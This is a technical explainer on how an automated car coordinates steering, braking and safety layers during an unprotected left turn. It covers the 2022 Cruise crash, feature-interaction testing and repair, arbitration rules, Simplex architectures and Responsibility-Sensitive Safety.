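All three solutions work on a dry road. On the slippery road, with the car still using 3 m/s² sideways, the tyres on each side can supply only about 2,530 N of braking. With the steering stuck, the allocator cannot reach both targets. If *Q* weights braking more heavily, the car slows at the full 2 m/s² but gets only about 850 N·m of the turning moment. If *Q* weights turning more heavily, the car gets the full moment but slows at only 1.5 m/s². The right choice depends on whether the greater danger is ahead of the car or beside it, which cannot be determined from the tyre forces, so the planner has to set the priority.

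### Separate controllers and priorities

Most of these functions began as separate products with their own software. Anti-lock braking keeps the wheels from locking, and stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from spinning or running wide. In the simplest arrangement that Mazzilli and colleagues describe, these systems share information but issue their commands independently.

In the example with the stuck steering, a separate speed controller would request 2,000 N of braking on each side, and a stability controller would add 2,000 N on the left to produce the turning moment. The left brakes would have to supply 4,000 N, and on the dry road the car would slow at 3 m/s² instead of 2. On the slippery road, the anti-lock brakes would cut the left side to about 2,530 N. The difference between the sides would shrink to 530 N, leaving about 420 N·m of turning moment, a quarter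 of what the car needs, even though each controller had calculated correctly for its own task.

A coordination layer can resolve such conflicts by priority. Under one common rule, it uses the highest-ranked actuator until that actuator reaches its limit, then adds the next. Another rule favours the actuator that can correct the most dangerous error. Rules like these are easy to predict, but the commands can change abruptly when control passes from one actuator to another. The coordinator also acts only after the controllers have issued conflicting commands, and each may have calculated them from a different model of the car. (Conflicts between whole driving functions, such as a planner and emergency braking, need an arbiter.)

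With separate controllers, a fault in one need not disable the others, and a manufacturer can buy each from a different supplier. A single central controller can use the tyres better, but it needs more computing power, is harder to extend and can disable everything if it fails. Mazzilli and colleagues consider arrangements in which separate controllers merely coexist unsuitable for automated driving. They favour layered designs, in which a supervisor and an allocator coordinate separate actuator controllers.

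*Multi-Objective Agent-Based Model Predictive Controller for Plug-and-Play Vehicle Control* (Zhong, Khoshnevisan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to keep the modules separate without losing the benefits of a joint solution. Each objective, such as holding speed or keeping the car stable, has its own optimiser. When two optimisers produce different commands for the same actuator, the system averages the commands, and each optimiser recalculates with a penalty for departing from the average. This repeats until the commands nearly agree. In simulations and on an electric car with independently controlled wheels, the method came close to the solution of a single integrated controller. The number of repetitions matters in a turn, though, because the car keeps moving during the calculations.

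To measure what steering and braking can achieve together, Van der Ploeg and colleagues had a Renault Espace make emergency lane changes at 65 km/h with steering only, with uneven braking only, and with both. The lanes were 3.25 m wide, and GPS recorded the path of the rear axle.

With steering only, the car moved sideways much later than with braking only, mainly because the steering system responded slowly, and it ended up two lanes to the left instead of one. With steering and braking together, the car moved sideways slightly faster than with braking only, while slowing at about 4 m/s². The braking still partly counteracted the steering, because braking one front wheel harder turned the steering away from that wheel, which opposed the lane change.

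This supports coordinating the actuators, but it is weak evidence that integrated software is better than separate controllers, because the test did not compare the two. The published results show only one run of each method. Van der Ploeg and colleagues did not tune the controller extensively, and they limited the actuators so that a driver could always take over. In their simulation of an evasive manoeuvre, the car stayed within 1 cm of its path, so simulated tracking errors are a poor guide to how an untuned system will behave on the road. The test was also run at three times the speed of a left turn at 6 m/s.

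### Actuator delay

After a steering command, nothing happens for a short dead time, and then there is a lag while the wheels move to the new angle. *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (2025) assumes 0.27 s of dead time for computing and data transmission, before the steering lag. At 6 m/s, a car travels 1.8 m in 0.3 s of dead time. If it goes straight for those 1.8 m when it should be starting a 12 m arc, the whole arc shifts forward by that distance. Without correction, the car ends up 1.8 m too far out in the street it enters, partly outside its lane.

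*Real-Time Constrained Trajectory Planning and Vehicle Control for Proactive Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes how a Volvo XC90 handled a delay of about this length in a 90-degree left turn on a test track near Gothenburg, with a simulated pedestrian who might cross. Steering commands took roughly 300 ms to reach the actuator, so the controller's model included the commands already on their way to predict where the car would be when a new one took effect. Steering measurements also arrived late, so the controller estimated the current angle from a model of the actuator.

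Ignoring delay can cause a crash. In a simulation in *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car without delay compensation overshot its first turn and hit an obstacle as it tried to return to its path. With compensation, it avoided the obstacle. But compensation relies on an accurate value for the delay, and every 0.1 s of error in that value shifts the start of the arc by 0.6 m.

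### What the planner needs to know

*Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* points out that a planner with the wrong grip value can produce a path that no controller could follow. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control* (2021) therefore gives the planner a force limit that changes along the path, based on predicted friction. This matters in a left turn because the road may be dry where the car waits and icy where it needs to brake. A waiting car also gets little information about grip from its own tyres, since it is hardly using them.

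The planner needs the condition of the actuators too. Van der Ploeg and colleagues calculate the available braking force as

*F* = μ_f *N*_f *S*_f + μ_r *N*_r *S*_r

*N* is the load on the front (f) or rear (r) wheels, and *S* is how well their brakes work, from 0 (failed) to 1 (healthy). If the front brakes fail on a dry road, a car whose weight is split evenly between the front and rear wheels at rest can slow at only about 3.7 m/s², because braking also takes load off the rear tyres.

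In the running example, the planner assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s², so it can begin braking as late as 1.9 s after starting and still stop short of the conflict zone. If only 3.7 m/s² is available, it has to begin by 1.8 s. The difference is small, but a car that waits until 1.9 s stops with its front bumper 0.8 m inside the zone. A slippery road has almost the same effect, even when the brakes work properly.

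The planner also has to account for steering limits. The Volvo's steering actuator, for example, restricted the wheel angle according to speed. If a fault halves the steering angle, a turn planned with a 12 m radius widens to a radius of about 24 m, and the car is roughly 0.75 m off its path after travelling 6 m. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) simulates a 50% loss of steering output and adjusts the controller's formulas and limits to match the fault. If the car cannot make the planned turn with its remaining steering, the planner has to choose a wider path or stop the car before the commit point.

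### Steering and braking after a fault

In a conventional car, power steering can switch itself off after a fault because the driver can still turn the wheels by hand. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues call a system fail-safe if it moves to a safe state like this after a fault. A car without an attentive driver needs fail-operational steering, which keeps working after any first electronic fault. One method uses three controllers and ignores any that disagrees with the other two. Another uses two units, each of which shuts itself off when it detects its own fault.

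The motors need backup as well. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) gives the example of an electronic steering system with two motors. When one stops producing torque, the system stays fail-operational only if the other can supply the full torque. After the first fault, the car may have no backup left, so it should not begin another unprotected left turn.

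Becker and colleagues also suggest uneven braking as the backup for fail-safe steering. According to the survey *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (2021), braking or driving the front wheels individually can turn the steering itself, but only with suitable suspension geometry. On the Renault, the braking forces turned the steering the wrong way.

Steering with the brakes also slows the car, which is a problem after the commit point. Three seconds after starting, the car in the running example is moving at 6 m/s and needs another 8 m to clear the conflict zone. If its steering fails and the backup slows it at 4 m/s², as in the Renault test, it stops after 4.5 m with its rear still 3.5 m inside the zone. To clear the zone, it would have to slow at less than 2.25 m/s². A gentle turn may need less braking than an emergency lane change, and the drive motors can make up some of the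 lost speed, as long as the tyres have enough grip for both.

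## When two sub-systems give conflicting commands

At about 11 p.m. on 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise robotaxi on Geary Boulevard in San Francisco began a left turn on a green light. Partway through the turn it braked hard and stopped, and an oncoming Toyota Prius hit its rear right side. People in both cars were treated for minor injuries, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Car Crash Under Review*.

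The command to brake came from the "reflexive planner", a safety feature of Cruise's ADS. Cruise gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). The Prius was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right-turning traffic, where the speed limit was 25 mph. The ADS predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, so the reflexive planner braked to avoid a front-end collision. The Prius then left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the robotaxi.

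| | Prius turns right | Prius goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi brakes | The Prius passes in front | The Prius hits the robotaxi's rear (the actual outcome) |
| Robotaxi continues | Front-end collision | The robotaxi may clear the intersection in time |

Cruise's defence is that the ADS had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. This can be a sound way to decide. Let *p* be the probability that the Prius turns right, *F* the harm from a front-end collision and *S* the harm from a collision with the robotaxi's rear. If the other two outcomes are harmless, braking has the lower expected harm when *pF* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or

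*p* > *S* / (*F* + *S*)

If a front-end collision is three times as harmful, the robotaxi should brake whenever the probability of a right turn is above 25%, even when the Prius is more likely to go straight.

The weak point is the prediction that the Prius would turn right. Cruise's only stated reason for it is the lane the Prius was in, but the car's speed suggested that it would not turn. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, a car can follow an arc of 10 m radius at no more than √(0.9 × 9.81 × 10) = 9.4 m/s, or 21 mph. The driver would have had to slow the car by about half before turning.

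The police report named the other vehicle as the "party at most fault" because of its speed and its use of the right-turn lane. Cruise said it had not received a police citation, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Even so, Cruise stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where the cars drove. On 6 July it released new software with better prediction, then gradually brought the turns back. Cruise says the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, but gives no test results.

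Cruise also says this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Because a single incident gives only a rough estimate, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 26,000 turns.

The recall covered the software in 80 vehicles. Cruise called its report voluntary, and its original filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), says the company submitted it in deference to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reports that NHTSA said the law required the filing. The agency described the defect as software that could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little when a road user suddenly changed course.

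Neither of Cruise's filings explains how the reflexive planner took over from the software carrying out the turn, or whether any other sub-system could have cancelled the braking.

### Brake or continue

The running example shows why a hard stop in mid-turn is risky. Three seconds after starting, the car has travelled 9 m and is moving at 6 m/s, with its front bumper 4 m inside the 7 m conflict zone. It passed its commit point about a second earlier. If it now brakes at 6 m/s², it travels another 3 m and stops at 4.0 s with its whole length in the zone. If it instead keeps accelerating at 2 m/s², its rear bumper leaves the zone at 4.1 s, only 0.1 s after it would have stopped.

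An oncoming car due at 4.5 s will pass behind the turning car if the turning car continues. If the turning car brakes instead, the oncoming car will hit it unless the oncoming driver also stops. If the oncoming car is due at 3.8 s, neither continuing nor braking prevents the collision, but a turning car that continued would have about half its length out of the zone by then, while one that braked would still be entirely inside.

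Braking is still better if the danger is in the turning car's own path. Suppose a pedestrian steps into a crosswalk that begins 2 m beyond the zone, which is 5 m ahead of the front bumper. The car stops 2 m short of the crosswalk if it brakes, but reaches it at 3.7 s, moving at 7.5 m/s (17 mph), if it continues.

The stopped car now blocks the oncoming lane, so the oncoming driver has to stop too. With the 6.1 s gap from the running example, an oncoming car at 40 mph is about 47 m away when the turning car begins to brake. A driver who reacts within 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 45 m to stop. One who takes 1.5 s to react hits the turning car at about 9 m/s (20 mph). Braking therefore avoids a likely collision with a pedestrian but risks a collision between two cars, at a speed their occupants will probably survive.

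Braking can also be right if the oncoming car has already stopped or is in a lane that the turning car has not reached. Suppose the 7 m zone has two 3.5 m lanes, and only the farther one has traffic. If the turning car begins to brake at 2.5 s, it stops 3.3 m inside the zone, just short of the farther lane. If it begins half a second later, it can no longer stop before that lane.

The right response therefore depends on where the danger is and how far the turn has progressed. An arbiter that receives only a command to brake at 6 m/s² and a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² has neither piece of information.

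### Feature interaction

Software engineers call this kind of problem a feature interaction. A feature is a separately built function, such as cruise control or emergency braking, and a feature interaction is behaviour that appears only when several functions run together. Some interactions are intended, such as emergency braking interrupting cruise control when a car ahead stops. If cruise control overrides the braking instead, the car may crash even though both functions meet their own specifications.

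Switching off one of the functions prevents the conflict but also removes its protection, as in the Tempe crash, where Volvo's emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. Engineers can also look for conflicts in the design, for instance with STPA, a hazard analysis that covers unsafe commands. But the number of combinations to check grows quickly. Four functions form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten functions form 1,013. Each combination may also behave differently depending on speed, distance and weather.

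Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, therefore had a program search for dangerous interactions in simulation. They published the work in 2018 and tested two versions of SafeDrive, a partial self-driving system from the Luxembourg company IEE. Both versions had the same four functions:

- Cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.
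- Traffic-sign recognition obeys stop signs and speed limits.
- Pedestrian protection brakes for people in front of the car.
- Emergency braking does the same for other objects.

All four sub-systems can brake and accelerate, and cruise control and sign recognition can also steer. The arbiter in this design is an integration component that decides which sub-system's command reaches the actuators at each moment. IEE's engineers had written two sets of rules for it, one for each version.

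Each simulated test had a car ahead, a pedestrian crossing the road, and a stop sign or speed limit. The search varied their positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction and the fog density to find violations of five requirements: hit no pedestrian, hit no car, stop at stop signs, obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance.

A random search would waste most of its time on harmless drives, and each simulation could take minutes. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues therefore scored every test by how close it came to exposing a fault in the rules. They gave each test a separate score for every combination of a branch in the arbiter's code and a safety requirement.

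| Score | Progress of the test |
|---|---|
| Above 2, up to 3 | It has not reached the branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It has reached the branch, but the arbiter has not replaced the responsible function's command with a less safe one |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The arbiter has made such an unsafe replacement, but the car still meets the requirement |
| 0 | The arbiter has made an unsafe replacement and the car violates the requirement |

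For example, if pedestrian protection commands 80% braking and the arbiter passes on only 40%, the weaker command is unsafe. Within each band, the score falls as the test gets closer to the next band. A genetic algorithm combined and altered the most promising tests, kept those that scored zero, and continued with the remaining pairs.

For comparison, the team ran the same algorithm with two simpler scores. One measured only whether tests reached every branch of the arbiter's code. The other also measured how close the car came to violating a requirement, but did not account for unsafe replacements. The team ran the algorithm 20 times with each score on each version, for 12 hours per run.

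A test counted as an interaction failure only if the full system violated a requirement that the responsible function met when it ran alone. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found per run.

| Score that guided the search | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, violations and unsafe replacements | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

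The tests reached every branch of the arbiter's code in every run, with all three scores. A developer who used code coverage to decide when to stop testing would therefore have missed most of these failures, which depend less on which branch runs than on whether it runs at the wrong moment.

IEE's engineers watched simulations of four failures that the team had picked at random. They agreed that all four came from interactions, said they had not known about these failures, and suggested changes to the rules. They did not review the other failures, so some of the failures in the table may share a cause.

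The search would need a different score for the left turn. The current score rates harder braking as safer than gentler braking, which is reasonable on a straight road with a pedestrian ahead. But an arbiter can cause a crash mid-turn by replacing the planner's acceleration with hard braking. The score would never count this replacement as unsafe, so it would not direct the search toward tests that resemble the Cruise crash. One solution is to reverse the score after the commit point, so that braking counts as unsafe unless something blocks the exit.

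### Repairing the rules

Finding a failure does not show how to fix it, because changing a rule to prevent one failure can cause another. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, automated the repair with a method called ARIEL. They tested it on two systems, each with the same four functions and 204 rules for choosing between those functions.

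The system checks the rules in order, and the first one whose conditions hold determines which function gets control. In one failure, the car was following a faster car towards a 50 km/h sign. The rule for cruise control came before the rule for speed limits, so the car kept following the one ahead and broke the limit. ARIEL swapped the two rules and made the speed-limit rule apply further from the sign, so the car had time to slow down.

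To decide where to make a change, ARIEL gives each statement in the rules a suspicion score. In words, the formula is

suspicion = share of failure severity / (share of passing tests + share of failing tests)

The numerator counts only the failing tests in which the statement was in use at the moment of failure, weighted by severity. The denominator counts all tests that used the statement at any time.

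Suppose one failure has a severity of 0.8 and another 0.2. Two statements were each used in half of the passing tests and both failing ones, but the first was in use when the severe failure happened and the second when the mild one happened. Their scores are 0.8/1.5 = 0.53 and 0.2/1.5 = 0.13. ARIEL picks statements at random in proportion to their scores, so it would change the first statement four times as often as the second.

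ARIEL can change a threshold or an operator in a rule's conditions, or move the rule up or down the list. It then reruns all the tests. It keeps partial repairs that improve on at least one requirement, even if they make another worse, and builds on them until one set of rules passes every test. Each round takes 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the system.

The first system failed four of its nine tests and the second failed two of its seven. The table compares ARIEL with three other search methods after 16 hours.

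| Method | Runs that repaired all four failures in the first system | Runs that repaired both failures in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| ARIEL | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Random repairs, often with several changes | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Random repairs with one change | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Genetic programming | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

ARIEL took an average of 5 hours for the first system and 11 hours for the second. Genetic programming, a common method for repairing software, did badly mainly because it tests a whole group of candidates in every round. The simulations were so slow that no run got past its second round.

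When the engineers who had developed the systems tried to fix the same failures, they nearly always proposed adding a rule. They still preferred ARIEL's repairs, because a longer list of rules is harder to maintain and new rules can introduce new faults. But ARIEL cannot add a rule, so it cannot help when the right one is missing. For example, if no rule covers the conflict zone, reordering the existing rules will not make the car clear it.

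The repaired rules may also work only in the tests. The sets of nine and seven tests reached every branch of the rules, but in the 2018 experiment, tests chosen for coverage alone revealed few interaction failures. A developer should therefore search for interactions again after each repair.

### Choosing between the commands

A car can resolve a conflict between commands in several ways while it is driving. The next table applies them to four situations in the running example. In each situation, the planner commands the car to keep accelerating at 2 m/s², and an emergency function commands it to brake at 6 m/s². The oncoming car in the second column appears 1.5 s after the start, and the other three situations begin at 3 s.

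| Method | Oncoming car is speeding; turning car can still stop before the zone | Oncoming car due at 4.5 s, exit clear | Pedestrian 5 m ahead | Pedestrian 10 m ahead, oncoming car due at 5.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best response* | *Brake* | *Continue* | *Brake* | *Hold speed for 1 s, then brake* |
| Planner has priority | Drives into the zone | Continues | Drives into the crosswalk | Drives into the crosswalk |
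| Emergency function has priority, or the hardest braking wins | Brakes | Stops in the zone | Brakes | Stops in the zone |
| Arbiter with rules for each phase | Brakes | Continues | Brakes | Stops in the zone |
| Ranked rules | Brakes | Continues | Brakes | Holds speed, then brakes |
| Partial weakening | Brakes | Continues | Finds no compromise | Holds speed, then brakes |

The results for the last two methods assume correct predictions, a suitable choice of rules and limits, and enough time for the calculations.

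With **fixed priority**, engineers rank the functions in advance, and the highest-ranked function that issues a command takes control. This method is easy to understand and quick to run. It suits functions whose order of importance never changes, such as pedestrian protection and cruise control. But during a left turn, the correct order changes at the commit point. The car may stop in front of an oncoming vehicle if the emergency function ranks highest, or hit a pedestrian the planner has missed if the planner does.

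**The most cautious command.** Another approach is to give each actuator the most cautious value requested, such as the hardest braking. This works well before the commit point. A car that begins to brake at 1.5 s stops 2 m before the zone, and if the alarm was false, it only misses the gap in traffic. After the commit point, this approach has the same fault as giving the emergency function priority.

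It also lets any function slow the car, so each added function adds false alarms. If three functions each independently raise a false alarm in one turn in 1,000, about three turns in 1,000 will include needless braking. If the car brakes for even 0.3 s at the three-second mark and then accelerates again, it leaves the zone at 4.5 s instead of 4.1 s and loses a quarter of its 1.5 s margin.

Choosing the safest value for each actuator separately can also combine braking and steering commands that together need more grip than the tyres have.

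Hard braking was a wider problem for Cruise. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) summarises an investigation opened in December 2022, in which the agency counted 7,632 hard-braking events. The count covers every event above certain thresholds, including appropriate braking, so it does not show how often the cars braked needlessly. NHTSA also found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. In August 2024, Cruise recalled its software again, this time for unexpected braking. Possible causes included wrong predictions about vehicles following closely behind and mistaken reactions to a perceived risk ahead.

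**An arbiter with rules for each phase.** The order of priority can change as the turn progresses:

| Phase | Rule |
|---|---|
| Waiting | Any command to stay stopped wins |
| Moving, before the commit point | Any command to brake wins |
| Between the commit point and leaving the zone | The car continues unless something blocks its path ahead |
| Clear of the zone | Any command to brake wins, with attention to traffic behind |

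To apply these rules, the arbiter needs the emergency function to send, along with its braking command, what the danger is, where it is and when the car would reach it. The arbiter also needs the current commit point, which depends on the brakes and the road.

These rules might not have prevented the Cruise crash. The ADS predicted that the Prius would turn into the robotaxi's path, so the arbiter would have received a report of danger ahead and allowed the braking. The arbiter can correct a bad choice between two commands, but it cannot independently check the prediction they are based on.

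The arbiter also has to pick one of the two commands. If a pedestrian is 10 m ahead, braking at once stops the car in the zone, even though it could have used most of those 10 m to drive out of it before stopping.

The system can compare complete plans instead of choosing between commands. In a design called a rulebook, engineers rank rules by importance, and software measures how badly each plan breaks each rule. The software picks the plan that breaks the top rule least. If several plans tie, it compares them on the next rule, and so on down the list.

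Suppose the car's rules, in order of priority, are to avoid hitting pedestrians, avoid hitting vehicles, avoid stopping in the conflict zone, and brake gently. A pedestrian is in a crosswalk that begins 7 m beyond the zone and 10 m ahead of the car.

| Plan | Pedestrian | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at once at 6 m/s² | Stops 7 m short of the crosswalk | Blocks its path |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Reaches the crosswalk at 4.4 s at 8.7 m/s (20 mph) | Clears the zone at 4.1 s |
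| Hold 6 m/s for 1 s, then brake at 6 m/s² | Stops 1 m short of the crosswalk | Clears the zone at 4.4 s |

The top rule eliminates accelerating, and the next rule eliminates braking at once. That leaves a plan that neither the planner nor the emergency function proposed. It works only because the 5 m car fits between the zone and the crosswalk. If the crosswalk began 2 m beyond the zone, no plan could keep the car clear of both, and the ranking would favour braking for the pedestrian.

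A strict ranking works poorly with small probabilities. Taken literally, it would make the car accept a 50% risk of hitting another vehicle to avoid a 0.1% risk of hitting a pedestrian. Engineers can make the top rule ignore risks below a threshold, but then the car's choice depends on that threshold and on the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. The system also needs time to generate candidate plans, and the best possible plan may not be among them.

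*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) criticises methods that follow one function's commands and discard the others'. It proposes relaxing the requirements of both functions only as much as needed for the system to meet them together.

This needs a measure of how well the system meets each requirement, which they call robustness. If a drone must stay above 5 m, flying at 10 m has a robustness of 5, and flying at 3 m has a robustness of −2. Engineers also set a minimum version of each requirement, for example to stay above 2 m. When two functions conflict, a solver predicts the effect of possible actions over the next few steps and looks for

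minimum of (weakening of requirement 1 + weakening of requirement 2)

without going below either minimum. If there is no solution, the system carries out one of the original commands.

Chu and colleagues tested this on simulated drones. One drone had to deliver an organ to a hospital on time but land when its battery fell below 40%. The system could lower the landing threshold to 20% but could not relax the delivery requirement. Another drone had to stay away from a pursuing drone and the edge of its permitted area. For each task, they ran 25 random scenarios with two versions of their method and two fixed orders of priority.

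On average, partial weakening met the combined requirements better than fixed priority did, but it did not reliably guarantee the minimum requirements. In the worst case for the pursued drone, the robustness of the boundary requirement was −22 with partial weakening and −46 when avoiding the pursuer had priority. Chu and colleagues had expected partial weakening to give a stronger guarantee than fixed priority, but they report that the results did not support this.

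In the left turn, the method suits the pedestrian 10 m ahead. If the emergency function should stop the car 2.5 m short of the crosswalk, the car can travel at most 7.5 m. If the planner should leave the rear bumper 0.5 m clear of the zone, the car must travel at least 8.5 m. The system could relax both requirements and stop the car after 8.2 m, leaving 1.8 m to the crosswalk and 0.2 m between the rear bumper and the zone.

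The calculation took an average of 0.28 s, which was fast enough for a drone controller that updated twice a second. In 0.28 s, a car at 6 m/s would travel 1.7 m, and a planner running at 10 Hz would produce nearly three new plans.

Some conflicts also can't be resolved by compromise. With the pedestrian 5 m ahead, the car must stop within 5 m to avoid the crosswalk but travel 8 m to clear the zone. If it braked at an intermediate 3 m/s², it would reach the crosswalk at 2.4 m/s (5 mph) and stop with its rear still 2 m inside the zone. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit critical functions such as emergency braking, for which they consider fixed priority better.

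## Safety layers that can overrule the planner

A planner that weighs many predicted futures is too complex to verify completely, especially if parts of it are learned. Many designs therefore include a simpler sub-system, the safety layer, that can overrule the planner. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture.

### How Simplex works

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three components. A high-performance controller handles normal operation. A high-assurance controller is the backup and keeps the system safe, possibly with less speed or comfort. A decision module monitors the system's state and the high-performance controller's proposed commands. It switches to the backup if those commands may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. Only the backup and the decision module need rigorous verification,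 so a developer can retrain the planner without repeating that verification.

Deciding when to switch is the difficult part, because a backup that takes over too late can't help. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can start from it and keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The decision module has to switch while the system is still in such a state. Because the module checks only at intervals, designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system could move before the next check.

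In the running example, a state is recoverable if the turning car can stop short of the conflict zone or clear it before any oncoming car could arrive. To stop in time, the turning car must decide using data collected within about 1.4 s of the start. Checks run at 10 Hz, which reduces this limit by 0.1 s, so the last useful check uses data from about 1.3 s. At that moment, the car needs another 2.8 s to clear the zone. An oncoming car at 40 mph that accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 17.9 × 2.8 + 2.8² = 58 m in that time. If the oncoming car is closer than that, the decision module must overrule the planner and brake.

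If it is farther away, the turn can continue, but the backup controller now has to drive the car out of the zone. A backup that can only brake would leave the car with no recoverable states between the commit point and the exit.

Checking too far ahead makes the layer overcautious. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a version that calculates everywhere each vehicle could reach and switches away from the planner when these areas overlap. Over the whole 4.1 s turn, the oncoming car could travel between 27 m, if it brakes at 6 m/s², and 91 m, if it accelerates at 2 m/s². A decision module that waits until the last useful check predicts over a shorter period, so it rejects fewer safe turns.

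Engineers disagree about how much to prove about the backup in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some thoroughly verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, while others assume nothing about the backup, and both approaches can provide formal guarantees. The paper's example of a backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground, but a car in an intersection has no single escape manoeuvre like this.

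*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Its architecture uses checks during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This method suits the left turn because the correct backup depends on the traffic, and engineers cannot work out every case beforehand.

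### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A decision module also needs a precise definition of "unsafe". In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five rules of careful driving:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid hitting the car ahead.
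2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another road user fails to yield it.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

RSS is meant to keep the car from ever causing a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car with traffic on every side cannot stop others from driving into it.

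The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a* during the response time and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

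This example assumes both cars are travelling at 40 mph, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The table shows how much the result depends on these values.

| Change | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 19 m |
| The front car can brake at 9 m/s² | 21 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 32 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 34 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 39 m |

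When the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must carry out a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that this prevents rear-end collisions. Each response ends without a crash, with the car at a safe distance or a standstill, so the same argument applies to the next response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked version of the proof for motion along the road.

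When several cars are nearby, the software calculates a separate limit on the self-driving car's acceleration for each one and applies the strictest. The limits cannot conflict, because the definitions never require the car to speed up for one neighbour while braking for another.

### Right of way in the left turn

In the left turn, the oncoming car has priority. Under RSS, the turning car is at a safe distance as long as it could accelerate for its response time, then brake, and still stop before reaching the oncoming car's route. In the running example, this holds until about 1.4 s after the start.

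The turning car can also go ahead without priority if it is nearer to the crossing point and the oncoming car could stop in time even if the turning car braked hard. Suppose the oncoming driver is travelling at 40 mph, accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1 s response time and then brakes at 6 m/s². The oncoming car needs about 52 m to stop. The Simplex check described above required 58 m at nearly the same moment because it allowed for a driver who accelerates and never brakes.

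An oncoming car 52 m away arrives after 2.9 s at a steady speed. Adding the 1.4 s of movement and the initial 0.5 s delay gives a gap of 4.8 s, which is shorter than the 6.1 s that the planner in the running example requires. RSS would therefore allow some turns that this planner rejects. Neither driver would normally have to brake, but the turning car would clear the zone with only about 0.2 s to spare.

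Responsibility for braking also changes during the turn. If the distance becomes unsafe while the turning car can still stop short, the turning car must brake. If it becomes unsafe after the turning car has legitimately gone ahead, that car may drive on and the oncoming car must brake. Under the third rule, a green light gives the oncoming driver priority, but doesn't permit them to hit a car stuck in the intersection if they have room to stop.

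### What the proof assumes

Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, divide the RSS argument into a proof that no collision occurs if all vehicles follow the rules and an assumption that all vehicles do. Haydon and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because the rules are simple enough to serve as standards. That may hold for automated cars, but nobody can enforce a response time on a human driver. An oncoming driver who takes 2 s to respond needs about 80 m to stop, so one who is 52 m away cannot stop in time.

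More cautious limits reduce this risk but make the car wait more often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should help set the limits.

The car also has to assume a reasonable maximum speed for traffic it can't see, because planning for the fastest possible car in every hidden place would make driving impractical. In the running example, the opposing left-turner hides the oncoming lane beyond 52 m. A hidden car obeying a 25 mph limit would take about 4.6 s to arrive from there, just long enough for the turning car to clear the zone. At 40 mph, it would take 2.9 s. The Prius in the June 2022 Cruise crash was doing about 40 mph where the limit was 25.

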